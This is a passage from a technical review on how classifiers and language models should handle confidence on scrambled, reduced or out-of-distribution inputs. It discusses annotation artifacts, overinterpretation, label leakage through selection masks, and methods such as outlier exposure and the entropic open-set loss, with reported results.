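Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured how much information scrambling destroys. They trained a T5 language model to restore the order of scrambled sentences from Wikipedia, then tested it on two kinds of artificial sentence. The model recovered the order 94.8% of the time for sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can do the throwing, but 50.6% of the time for sentences like "Sam beats John", where either could be the winner.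 The second figure is about what choosing between the two orders at random would give.

For natural sentences, they estimated how much more probable the original sentence s becomes once the scrambled words t are known:

pmi(s; t) = log₂ [q(s | t) / p(s)]

Here q is the probability from the reordering model, and p is the probability from an ordinary language model. A high value means that the words largely determine their order. Across seven tasks, RoBERTa was more likely to keep its answer after scrambling when this value was high. The estimated effect was 1.87, but it is imprecise, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67. On SST-2, the model nearly always kept its answer regardless of the value. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, its answers were close to random for sentences whose order was hard to recover.

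Some of the behaviour that Gupta and colleagues call forcing meaning onto nonsense is therefore reasonable reconstruction. They also found that models trained only on shuffled sentences do nearly as well on normal ones, so the words alone are often enough to predict the label. Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much of the 79% this explains.

RoBERTa is over-confident on scrambled text whether or not that text has a right answer. By Sinha and colleagues' averages, RoBERTa-large gives the original label to roughly 67% of permuted MNLI pairs. Even if the original label is still correct for every shuffled pair, a calibrated model with that accuracy would have an average confidence of about 0.67. Gupta and colleagues measured 0.95, though they used a smaller RoBERTa and shuffled only the hypothesis.

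The assumption is weakest for mild scrambling. *Forced Invalidation* labels a shuffled sentence as invalid even if runs of three words stay together, though people can often follow such text. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) cites brain-imaging work in which shuffled sentences with intact local links produced a response in the language network comparable to that for normal sentences. Gupta and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by separating every pair of neighbouring words when they shuffle.

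### Newer models and scrambled text

More recent scrambling experiments have not measured a current model's confidence on permuted premises and hypotheses, so they cannot show whether the 2021 figures still hold.

Scrambling a sentence strongly affects how language models represent it. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the internal representations of pairs of models. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models received the same sentence, 0.44 when one received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when the words were scrambled. In the first layer, though, scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones, so the difference develops deeper in the network. The effect of scrambling also depends on the task. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) had two older multilingual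 models, mBERT and XLM-R, guess hidden words, and full scrambling reduced their accuracy almost to zero. Models of the same family can still assign the same entailment label to similarly scrambled sentences because that task demands much less of them.

Larger models are good at extracting meaning from disordered words. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that models could often explain scrambled four-character fixed expressions correctly even when they could not restore the order, something people can often do. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models handle strings unreadable to people by filtering out noise and inferring a meaning from the remaining words. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), researchers shuffled all the words in a written chain of reasoning and had models extract the answer. Three models got 62% to 90% of problems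 from a 2025 mathematics competition right, far more than without the reasoning. Only the reasoning was scrambled, not the problems, so this tests whether models can find an answer in disordered notes.

A model that can recover meaning from disordered text also needs to recognise when there is none, and the evidence for this is less encouraging. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) gave people and models garbled prompts such as "3e resigned 3is job wi23o92 any warning". Every model produced some nonsensical answers, but no person did. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used short strings of mixed scripts with no clear request. In its examples, models recognised that the prompt was unreadable and often wrote that they should ask for clarification or stop, but then kept generating text,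 sometimes for a task they had invented. The paper chose these examples to illustrate types of failure, so they don't show how common this behaviour is.

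## Should a model be unsure when the remaining fragment does predict the label?

The entropy term treats every reduced or scrambled input as if it had no right answer. People usually can't answer from such inputs, but a fragment that means nothing to a person may still predict the label in the dataset. Suppose hypotheses reduced to the word "sleeping" were contradictions 80% of the time. A confidence of 0.8 in "contradiction" would then be correct, and training the model to lower it to 0.33 would make the model ignore evidence.

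### Image classifiers that need 5% of the pixels

Much of the evidence for this objection comes from images. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, use the word overinterpretation for a classifier that finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where a person sees nothing relevant. They search for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of pixels S on which the confidence in the predicted class c still reaches a threshold τ:

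f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the image with every pixel outside S set to the average value over all images. The search removes pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. Unlike input reduction, this search accepts only fragments on which the model is highly confident.

CIFAR-10 contains 1,024-pixel photographs in ten classes. At τ = 0.99, three standard networks needed an average of only 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or about two dozen. Temperature scaling made little difference, raising the average from 2.4% to 2.9% for the ResNet20 network and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18.

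The researchers then kept the top-ranked 5% of pixels in every image and masked the rest. The networks' average confidence was 0.012 to 0.035 higher on these images than on the full ones. Four people each tried to classify 100 of the masked images and got 19.2% right. With half of the pixels kept, they got 68.2% right.

This confidence could still be a calibration fault. To find out whether the remaining pixels predict the class, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the 5% images, with the true labels, and tested them on 5% versions of the test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

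| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Trained on full images, tested on chosen 5% | Trained on full images, tested on random 5% | Trained and tested on chosen 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

With the chosen pixels, the new networks lost at most 1.1 points compared with full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns, which also hold in the test set. Random pixels contain evidence too, since a network trained on them is right about half the time, even though one trained on full images does no better than chance on them.

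On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the Inception v3 network classified 77.2% of full images correctly. New copies reached 71.4% when trained and tested on the chosen 10% of pixels, and 64.5% on a random 10%. The pixels that were enough for a confident answer were often in the background, such as the plate and table around a pizza or the bamboo around a giant panda. Bamboo is good evidence for a panda in ImageNet, but it would mislead a classifier shown a photo of an empty bamboo grove.

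### Clues in the wording of text datasets

Entailment datasets contain similar clues because of how people wrote them. For SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can judge entailment without the premise, yet the classifier was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against a baseline of about 35%.

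The researchers trace these scores to annotation artifacts, which are patterns left by the workers' habits. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". They added a cause or purpose to make a neutral sentence, and used words such as "nobody" to make a contradiction. Length is also a clue. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

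These clues appear in more than two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which classifiers that saw only the hypothesis beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Shuffled sentences also keep such clues. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, models trained only on shuffled sentences reached about 97% of the normal model's accuracy on intact MNLI pairs.

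Kruengkrai and Yamagishi repeated Carter's test on fact checking. They replaced the claims in the training and test sets with their reduced versions, left the evidence text whole, and trained new models with the true labels. For comparison, they also trained models on claims made of the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Claims used for training and testing | COVIDFACT | FEVER | VITAMINC |
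|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| Reduced | 81.4 | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Random tokens | 74.8 | 79.4 | 72.2 |

On FEVER, the models lost only 2.1 points when the claims were reduced to a few tokens, but 16.8 points when the tokens were random. The paper presents this gap as evidence that reduced claims contain valid statistical patterns.

### The choice of fragment can give the answer away

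The high scores on chosen fragments are weaker evidence than they seem, because the trained model that chose the fragments had already read the whole input. In COVIDFACT, for example, a supported claim links immunosuppression with a lower risk of severe respiratory illness in COVID-19 patients, and a refuted claim links it with a higher risk. Input reduction shortened the refuted claim to "is associated", and the model's confidence in "refuted" on those two words was 0.904, although the supported claim contains them too. The supported claim was shortened to "upp moderate respiratory".

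The words "is associated" fit both claims equally well. If the supported claim were cut down to the same two words, the model would receive the same input and wrongly answer "refuted". But a new model trained on the reduced claims would see "is associated" paired with "refuted" and "upp moderate respiratory" paired with "supported". It could learn to recover the first model's answer, which is usually right, from which words were kept.

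Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak in images. They used attribution methods to rank the pixels in CIFAR-10 images by importance, then trained a network on the positions of the selected pixels without their colours. The network reached almost 80% accuracy from the positions alone, compared with 85% for full images.

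Their analysis uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces the entropy of B. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the selected pixels, and x′ the image after some fixed rule has filled in the missing pixels. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is everything a new network could learn about the class from the filled-in image. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is what the pixel values add once the mask is known, and I(C; M) is the information about the class in the mask alone. The subtracted term, I(C; M | x′), is what the mask would add once the filled-in image is known. If every missing pixel gets the same value, the gaps are easy to see in the image, so this term is zero and I(C; M) counts in full.

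Carter and colleagues filled the missing pixels with a single value, so their new networks could see the mask. Further results in their paper suggest that this mattered. They trained each type of network on pixels chosen by each of the others, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Network that chose the pixels | ResNet20 trained on them | ResNet18 trained on them | VGG16 trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
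| ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

Accuracy depends on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 scores 94.88% when trained on the 5% of pixels chosen by ResNet18, but only 92.52% on full images, which include those same pixels. ResNet18 drops from 95.17% on full images to 92.53% on pixels chosen by ResNet20. Carter and colleagues take the results as proof that the patterns do not depend on the type of network. More likely, the chosen pixels encode the predictions of the network that chose them, including its mistakes.

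Other networks trained on full images classify the chosen pixels much less accurately. One ResNet18 classified images reduced to its own chosen 5% of pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, managed only 25.8% on the same images. Reduced text transfers better between models. A second entailment model agreed with the first on 81.3% of the reduced SNLI inputs. This suggests that the text fragments contain more evidence that different models use in the same way, though both models also received the full premise.

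### What selection can and cannot add

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show theoretically in *Don't be fooled* that if the method that picks the words knows the true label, the fragment can predict that label better than the full input does. They imagine a hospital note that indicates a 55% chance of readmission and includes the phrase "denies chest pain". Leaving out "denies" could raise the apparent chance to 80%.

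Input reduction and Carter's search use the model's predicted label, which is computed from the input. Jethani and colleagues prove that selecting parts of the input this way cannot beat the full input on average. It can still make the predicted label look too likely in individual cases by removing the evidence against it. For example, a confidence of 0.8 might be right on average for patients whose notes mention chest pain, but too high for a patient who denied having any.

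Training the selecting model and the predicting model together can make the leak more extreme. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes how the selector can then encode the label in the mask. With three labels, it could keep the first word to signal the first label, the second word for the second and the third word for the third, whatever the words were. Nobody trains input reduction to send such signals, but a new model can still learn from any that occur by accident.

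Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's random tokens avoid most, but not all, of the leak. Each random claim is as long as the reduced claim it replaces, and reduced claims differ in length by label. On COVIDFACT, refuted claims ended up far shorter than supported ones, so a model could do fairly well by counting tokens. The evidence text is also intact and may contain clues to the label. The 79.4% on FEVER therefore probably overestimates what a few random words of the claim add.

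The objection holds even when no model chose the fragments. Classifiers trained on hypotheses alone, on shuffled sentences or on random pixels all did far better than chance. But a random 5% of pixels gives an accuracy of about 50% on CIFAR-10, not 95%, and a hypothesis without its premise gives 67% on SNLI. Fragments do contain evidence about the label, but usually much less than the model's confidence on them implies.

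### How sure should the model be?

The FEVER model trained on complete claims was right 64.3% of the time on random fragments, with an ECE of 27.8%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.92. A model trained on such fragments was right 79.4% of the time, so an average confidence of 0.92 is too high for these inputs, but a uniform 0.33 for each label would be too low by a larger margin.

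An invented example shows how much loss each mistake causes. Suppose a lone word goes with one of three labels 80% of the time and with each of the others 10%. The loss is the average cross-entropy of a prediction, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The second column of losses applies if the pattern disappears in new data and all three labels become equally likely.

| Prediction | Cost while the pattern holds | Cost if the labels become equally likely |
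|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.639 | 1.609 |
| Uniform | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.937 | 3.077 |
| 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 1.981 | 6.602 |

While the pattern holds, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is the best possible prediction, and training towards uniform adds 0.46 nats. If the pattern disappears, the uniform answer is better by 0.51. Let q be the share of cases in which the pattern holds. The two predictions cost the same on average when

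0.639q + 1.609(1 − q) = 1.099

This gives q ≈ 0.53, so the uniform answer is better than (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) only if the pattern holds in fewer than about 53% of cases. Even then, it is not the best choice unless the pattern never holds. At q = 0.5, for example, the labels occur with probabilities of about 0.57, 0.22 and 0.22. Predicting those probabilities gives an average loss of 0.985, compared with 1.099 for the uniform answer and 1.124 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

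The table also shows why the entropy term can still help. Many models are far more certain than 0.8 on their reduced inputs. Above a confidence of about 0.99, a model does worse than a uniform answer even while the pattern holds, because the 20% of exceptions carry such a large penalty. Training such a model towards uniform makes it underconfident instead, which is a smaller error.

Whether a model should suppress a clue or report its true strength depends partly on how likely the clue is to hold in new data. The training data can't show this, because the pattern holds throughout them. For example, classifiers given only the hypothesis do well on SNLI and MNLI but poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset designed to be hard for existing models. A system that will classify more examples from the same source should report the clue's true strength, but one that must handle new writers has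 reason to trust the clue less.

The choice also depends on what the user takes the answer to mean. A person who asks a fact checker about a claim wants to know whether the evidence supports it. Suppose the model returns "refuted" with a confidence of 0.8 because false claims in its training data tended to contain a certain word. That confidence may be well calibrated, but it is not based on the evidence the user asked about. It is better for the model to decline to answer, for example by giving a nearly uniform output.

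Some clues also support legitimate inferences. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" is a more general category than "dog". If the premise describes two dogs and the hypothesis is reduced to "animals", a person could reasonably lean towards entailment. The entropy term penalises the model for the same inference, because it applies to every reduced input regardless of what the remaining words support.

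### Training on fragments with their true labels

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, propose teaching a model how strongly the words in an input predict its label. They double each training batch by adding a copy of every input with words removed at random. Each copy keeps the original label and 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, with the share also chosen at random. On six text classification datasets, this lowered accuracy on full inputs by an average of 0.7 points.

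The method was developed to make explanations more trustworthy. Tests such as leave-one-out depend on a model's output for damaged inputs, which ordinary training never covers. The example given is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Measuring a word's importance means replacing it with a placeholder that never occurred in training. The training data can't determine the output for that placeholder, so it depends largely on things like the random starting weights. A model's confidence on an unfamiliar fragment could be arbitrary in the same way. If the model is trained on fragments, its output on them depends on data instead.

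With enough data and a flexible enough model, the ideal output on a randomly masked input is the true distribution of labels given the words that remain. If the only remaining word occurs with a particular label 80% of the time, the model would give that label a probability of 0.8. If the word is uninformative, the model would output the overall label frequencies, which are nearly uniform in a balanced dataset. The model would become unsure where evidence is missing, without anyone having to decide in advance which fragments are meaningless. Random masking also avoids the leak described above, because no model chooses which words remain.

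Input dropout, one of two partial remedies that Carter and colleagues tested, works in a similar way. They set each pixel to zero with a probability of 0.2 during both training and testing, and kept the true labels. For ResNet18, accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 95.17% to 94.15%, but on images with added noise, blur and other damage it rose from 75.08% to 80.35%. The sufficient input subsets also grew, so the network needed more pixels to be confident, even though training never rewarded it for being unsure.

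Their other remedy was to average the outputs of five separately trained ResNet18 networks. This raised accuracy to 96.07% on ordinary images and 77.00% on damaged ones, and also enlarged the subsets. Since each network relies on different pixels, the average is confident only if enough pixels remain for several of them. Carter and colleagues consider both methods partial remedies that can't replace better training data.

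Unlike entropy training, training on true labels rewards the model for using artifacts, since a fragment may contain nothing else to use. The resulting confidence is right only for data with the same artifacts. In the invented example, the model would learn to predict 0.8, and its loss would be 1.609 nats per case if the pattern disappeared.

### Does the shortcut survive in complete inputs?

Suppressing a clue is worthwhile mainly if the model also stops relying on it in complete inputs. The training objective does not require that, because a model can also learn just to flatten its output on broken text. Such a model might compute its logits as

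z(x) = g(x) · (s(x) + r(x))

Here s(x) is a score from shortcuts such as the word "nobody", r(x) is a score from comparing the hypothesis with the premise, and g(x) is a factor that is 1 for complete sentences and 0 for fragments. Every fragment gets equal logits and therefore maximum entropy, which fully optimises the entropy term. On complete sentences, the model behaves exactly as it would without g(x).

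Suppose "nobody" adds 2 to the logit for contradiction, and the comparison with the premise adds 1 to the logit for entailment. On a complete pair whose correct label is entailment, the model would still answer "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.67. Training with the entropy term could keep input reduction from revealing this shortcut, because the model would have no preferred answer once only "nobody" was left.

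A real network need not have such a factor, and some evidence suggests a deeper change. In the salient-word test, the model trained with the entropy term kept the decisive word more often than the plain model, but this test also measured behaviour on fragments. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which training with an extra "invalid" class for shuffled text improved accuracy on some well-formed sentence pairs. Training on broken inputs can therefore affect how a model handles intact ones, though that experiment used a different remedy and targeted word order.

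Gururangan and colleagues provide a more direct test by dividing the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The Decomposable Attention Model scored 92.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% on the hard ones. If entropy training reduced a model's reliance on artifacts, its accuracy on the hard examples should rise, and its accuracy on the easy ones might fall. Feng and colleagues reported only the overall accuracy on SNLI, which hardly changed. We would expect this if the model still used the same clues in complete sentences, but opposite changes in the two groups could also have cancelled out.

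Another approach is to change the data so that the clue no longer predicts the label. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy examples can backfire. If the contradictions that contain "no" were removed, the word would predict the other two labels. They suggest balancing each clue across the labels instead. VITAMINC's edited evidence has a similar effect, because it makes the claim alone a poor predictor of the label. Yet Kruengkrai and Yamagishi could still cut VITAMINC claims to very few tokens without changing the plain model's answer.

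## Does the same method work on images from outside the training distribution?

Reduced and scrambled inputs are made from training examples, but researchers have also applied the penalty to intact inputs from another source, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The uniform target is easier to defend for these photographs because none of the classifier's labels can be right, whereas the few words left in a reduced hypothesis may still predict the label.

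Choosing the negative set is harder with out-of-distribution images than with fragments of training examples, because there is no limit to the images that belong to none of the classes. A classifier that has learnt to be unsure about house numbers may still be confident about bedrooms. The three main designs use almost the same loss and differ mostly in where they get their out-of-distribution inputs.

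### How to score a detector

Most of these experiments measure detection, meaning how well a score such as confidence separates foreign inputs from ordinary ones. A common measure is AUROC, which Moon and colleagues used on product reviews. Suppose three ordinary images have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two foreign ones have 0.95 and 0.50. There are six pairs of one ordinary and one foreign image, and the ordinary image has the higher confidence in four of them, so the AUROC is 67%.

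The other measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. If the confidence threshold is set so that 95 of 100 ordinary images pass, and 40 of 100 foreign images also pass, the FPR95 is 40%. Some papers instead count the foreign images as the positives and report the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95 of the 100 foreign ones. The two versions can give quite different numbers for the same model.

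Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so good detection doesn't show that the confidences are right. If a model's confidence is always above 0.98 on ordinary images and always 0.97 on foreign ones, detection is perfect, yet the model is badly over-confident on the foreign images.

### Generating images near the training data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add a penalty on foreign inputs x′ to the usual loss:

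L = −mean log f(y | x) + β · mean KL(u‖f(· | x′))

This is the direction of the KL divergence that still pushes hard when the model is almost certain.

They argue that foreign examples work best when they lie close to the ordinary data. In a two-dimensional demonstration with two clusters of ordinary points, they scattered 100 foreign points over a square from −50 to 50 in each direction. The trained network was still confident in empty areas near the clusters. When they scattered the 100 points over a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only around the clusters and unsure everywhere else, even outside the smaller square.

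To get such examples for images, they train a generative adversarial network (GAN) alongside the classifier. A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Each round of training has three steps.

1. Update the discriminator to tell ordinary images from generated ones.
2. Update the generator to make images that the discriminator takes for real but on which the classifier's output is close to uniform.
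3. Update the classifier to predict the correct labels on ordinary images and to give uniform outputs on generated ones.

The two requirements in the second step should lead the generator to produce images at the edge of the training data. But they also steer it towards images on which the classifier is already unsure, whereas input reduction searches for fragments on which the model is still confident.

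The table shows FPR95, in per cent, for VGGNet, a standard image network, with ordinary images as the positives. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs, TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and LSUN contains scenes such as classrooms. The fourth column shows a simpler version of the method that uses real foreign images and no GAN.

| Ordinary images | Foreign test images | Usual loss | Real foreign images in training | GAN images in training |
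|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 0.1 (same source as training) | 9.9 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 53.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.3 | 0.2 (same source as training) | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.4 | 90.1 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86.0 | 89.5 | 60.9 |

A digit classifier trained against CIFAR-10 photographs rejected nearly every foreign image. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against SVHN house numbers learnt to reject house numbers but became slightly worse on everything else. The GAN helped on all three foreign sets, but well over half of the foreign images were still accepted. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall. With the GAN, it rose from 80.14% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on SVHN.

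These results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Lee and colleagues chose β and other settings using 1,000 images from each out-of-distribution test source. A real system would not have those images in advance.

### The entropic open-set loss

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, use negative examples from real classes that the system doesn't need to recognise. Their entropic open-set loss for an input x is

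- −log f(y | x) if x belongs to a known class y
- −(1/K) Σₖ log f(k | x) if x is a negative example

Despite its name, the second line is cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, not entropy, so it pushes the model in the same way as Lee and colleagues' penalty.

They also propose an extension, the Objectosphere loss, which acts on the last layer before the logits. That layer's output is a list of numbers F(x), the features, and each logit is a weighted sum of them. If there are no constant terms and all the features are zero, every logit is zero and the softmax output is uniform. The extension uses the length of the feature list, ‖F(x)‖, and adds

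- λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)² for a known class
- λ · ‖F(x)‖² for a negative example

The first line penalises features shorter than a chosen length ξ, and the second pushes the features of negative examples towards zero. Multiplying the confidence by ‖F(x)‖ at test time gives the scaled version in the table below.

Dhamija and colleagues measure rejection and classification together by setting the threshold so that only 1% of unknown images pass as a known class, then reporting the percentage of known images that pass and receive the correct label. They trained the digit classifier with handwritten letters as negatives, and the CIFAR-10 classifier with half of CIFAR-100's broad categories. The other half of those categories served as unknowns.

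| Known / unknown images | Usual loss | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits / Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 | – |
| CIFAR-10 / other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |

The uniform target works very well on digits. On CIFAR-10, it is hardly better than a background class (an extra label for everything unknown), and it does worse than no treatment when the unknown images are house numbers. The stricter measure matters because an application that must reject 99% of unknown images would also have to reject most valid photographs.

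Unlike most detection papers, this one also reports entropy. On unknown images, the digit classifier's average entropy rose from 0.32 to 1.98, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten labels. On digits it rose only from 0.015 to 0.050. The training therefore removed most of the network's unjustified confidence on characters it had never seen, while barely reducing its certainty on digits.

The result again depended on the choice of negatives. Training the digit classifier against letters protected it against CIFAR photographs, but training it against CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters. Dhamija and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between letters and digits.

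### Outlier exposure

Instead of looking for foreign examples close to the training data, one can use a very varied collection. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a trained classifier and fine-tune it on

L = −mean log f(y | x) + λ · mean H(u, f(· | x′))

where x′ comes from a large auxiliary dataset. This penalty trains the network in the same way as that of Lee and colleagues.

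For small images, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, as auxiliary data, after removing pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For larger images, they used ImageNet pictures from about 22,000 classes, excluding those in the usual 1,000. They fine-tuned most image networks for ten epochs with λ = 0.5. They chose λ using artificial foreign inputs, such as ordinary pictures cut into 16 tiles and rearranged, rather than the foreign test sets. The results below are percentages averaged over several foreign test sets. Foreign images count as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged.

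| Ordinary images | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The method also worked on text, in small recurrent networks trained with Wikipedia sentences as the foreign inputs. With detectors set to catch 90% of foreign texts, the share of ordinary texts also flagged fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 43.5% to 0.8% for a classifier of questions.

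Results were weaker than these averages on some out-of-distribution images that closely resemble the training images. FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1% when the CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on CIFAR-10 images, and it rose from 87.3% to 87.5% for a scene classifier tested on 69 new kinds of scene. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved more on CIFAR-100 images, with FPR95 falling from 43.5% to 28.0%.

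Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the GAN method with its default settings and a single model for all out-of-distribution test sets. On CIFAR-10, it raised FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%, although AUROC improved slightly. Fine-tuning the same network with outlier exposure then reduced FPR95 to 11.8%. Much of the GAN method's earlier success may therefore have depended on tuning it for each out-of-distribution source.

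The variety of the auxiliary images mattered more than their number. Using only 50,000 of them hardly reduced performance. When CIFAR-100 served as the auxiliary data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, increasing the number of CIFAR-100 classes from 10 to 30 helped considerably, but using more than 50 added almost no further benefit.

A model trained on reduced text can learn to recognise damage instead of using the missing words, and two other failures resemble this problem. When the auxiliary set consisted of ordinary images with added noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything new. With text, detection was much weaker unless the researchers first processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the ordinary data. They suggest that without this step, the network could satisfy the loss by using easy cues to where a text came from.

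Fine-tuning raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training the network with the auxiliary images from the start lowered the error rate to 4.26% and FPR95 to 6.2%, but this takes more time and memory.

### Does better detection bring better calibration?

Hendrycks and colleagues report that outlier exposure improves calibration, but they tested this on equal numbers of images from inside and outside the training distribution and counted every prediction on the outside images as wrong. Their measure is similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root. With temperature scaling applied to the models both with and without outlier exposure, the error fell from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100 when outlier exposure was used.

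When half the test images come from outside the training distribution, calibration error can fall entirely because of changes on that half. Suppose a model gives 0.95 confidence to 100 ordinary images and gets 95 right, and gives the same confidence to 100 foreign images, which all count as wrong. Its accuracy at that confidence is 47.5%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.475. If training lowers confidence on the foreign images to 0.10 and leaves the ordinary predictions unchanged, the gap is zero on the ordinary images and 0.10 on the foreign ones, an average of 0.05.

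The remaining 0.10 comes from the softmax, because with ten labels the highest probability can't be lower than 0.1 even when no label is right. Hendrycks and colleagues correct for this by rescaling confidence p to (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which turns a uniform output into a confidence of zero. This further reduced the CIFAR-10 figure from 9.3% to 6.7%.

Lee and colleagues measured ECE on ordinary images alone. Training with GAN images lowered it from 18.45% to 14.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.30% to 5.13% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling a network trained without those images lowered ECE much further, to 7.07%, and combining the two methods gave 6.19%. The penalty on out-of-distribution inputs can improve ordinary calibration a little, but it is a poor substitute for a method designed for that purpose.

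### What happens when the two sources overlap

Foreign training images may resemble ordinary ones, and the model then has to compromise. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the best possible output for this case. Let r be the probability that image x came from the ordinary source and not the foreign one, and let p(y | x) be the true probability of label y if x is ordinary. With a uniform target on foreign images, the ideal classifier outputs

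f(y | x) = r · p(y | x) + (1 − r) / K

The weight λ affects r because it sets how common foreign images are assumed to be. For an image that occurs equally often in both sources, r is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.67 at λ = 0.5.

This formula implies that the penalty can make a model under-confident on ordinary images. Suppose there are ten labels, the top label is right for 95% of ordinary images of a certain kind, and r = 0.9. The model's confidence will be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.865, which is too low if no foreign images turn up in use. Lower confidence may help an over-confident network such as the VGGNet above, but it would worsen the calibration of the newer classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested, which were already under-confident.

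The formula also combines doubt about an image's class and doubt about whether the image is ordinary into one confidence value. An image that is certainly ordinary but equally likely to show either of two classes gets a confidence of 0.5. An image with r = 0.5 gets the same confidence if, assuming it is ordinary, the most likely of ten classes has a probability of 0.9, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.5.

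The full outputs are easier to tell apart. The ambiguous image has two probabilities of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. The other image has one probability of 0.5 and the rest spread evenly over nine labels, which gives an entropy of 1.79. This may help explain why Hendrycks and colleagues got better detection by scoring each image with H(u, f) instead of the model's confidence. On Tiny ImageNet, the change cut FPR95 from 14.0% to 7.5%.

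### A background class or an energy score instead

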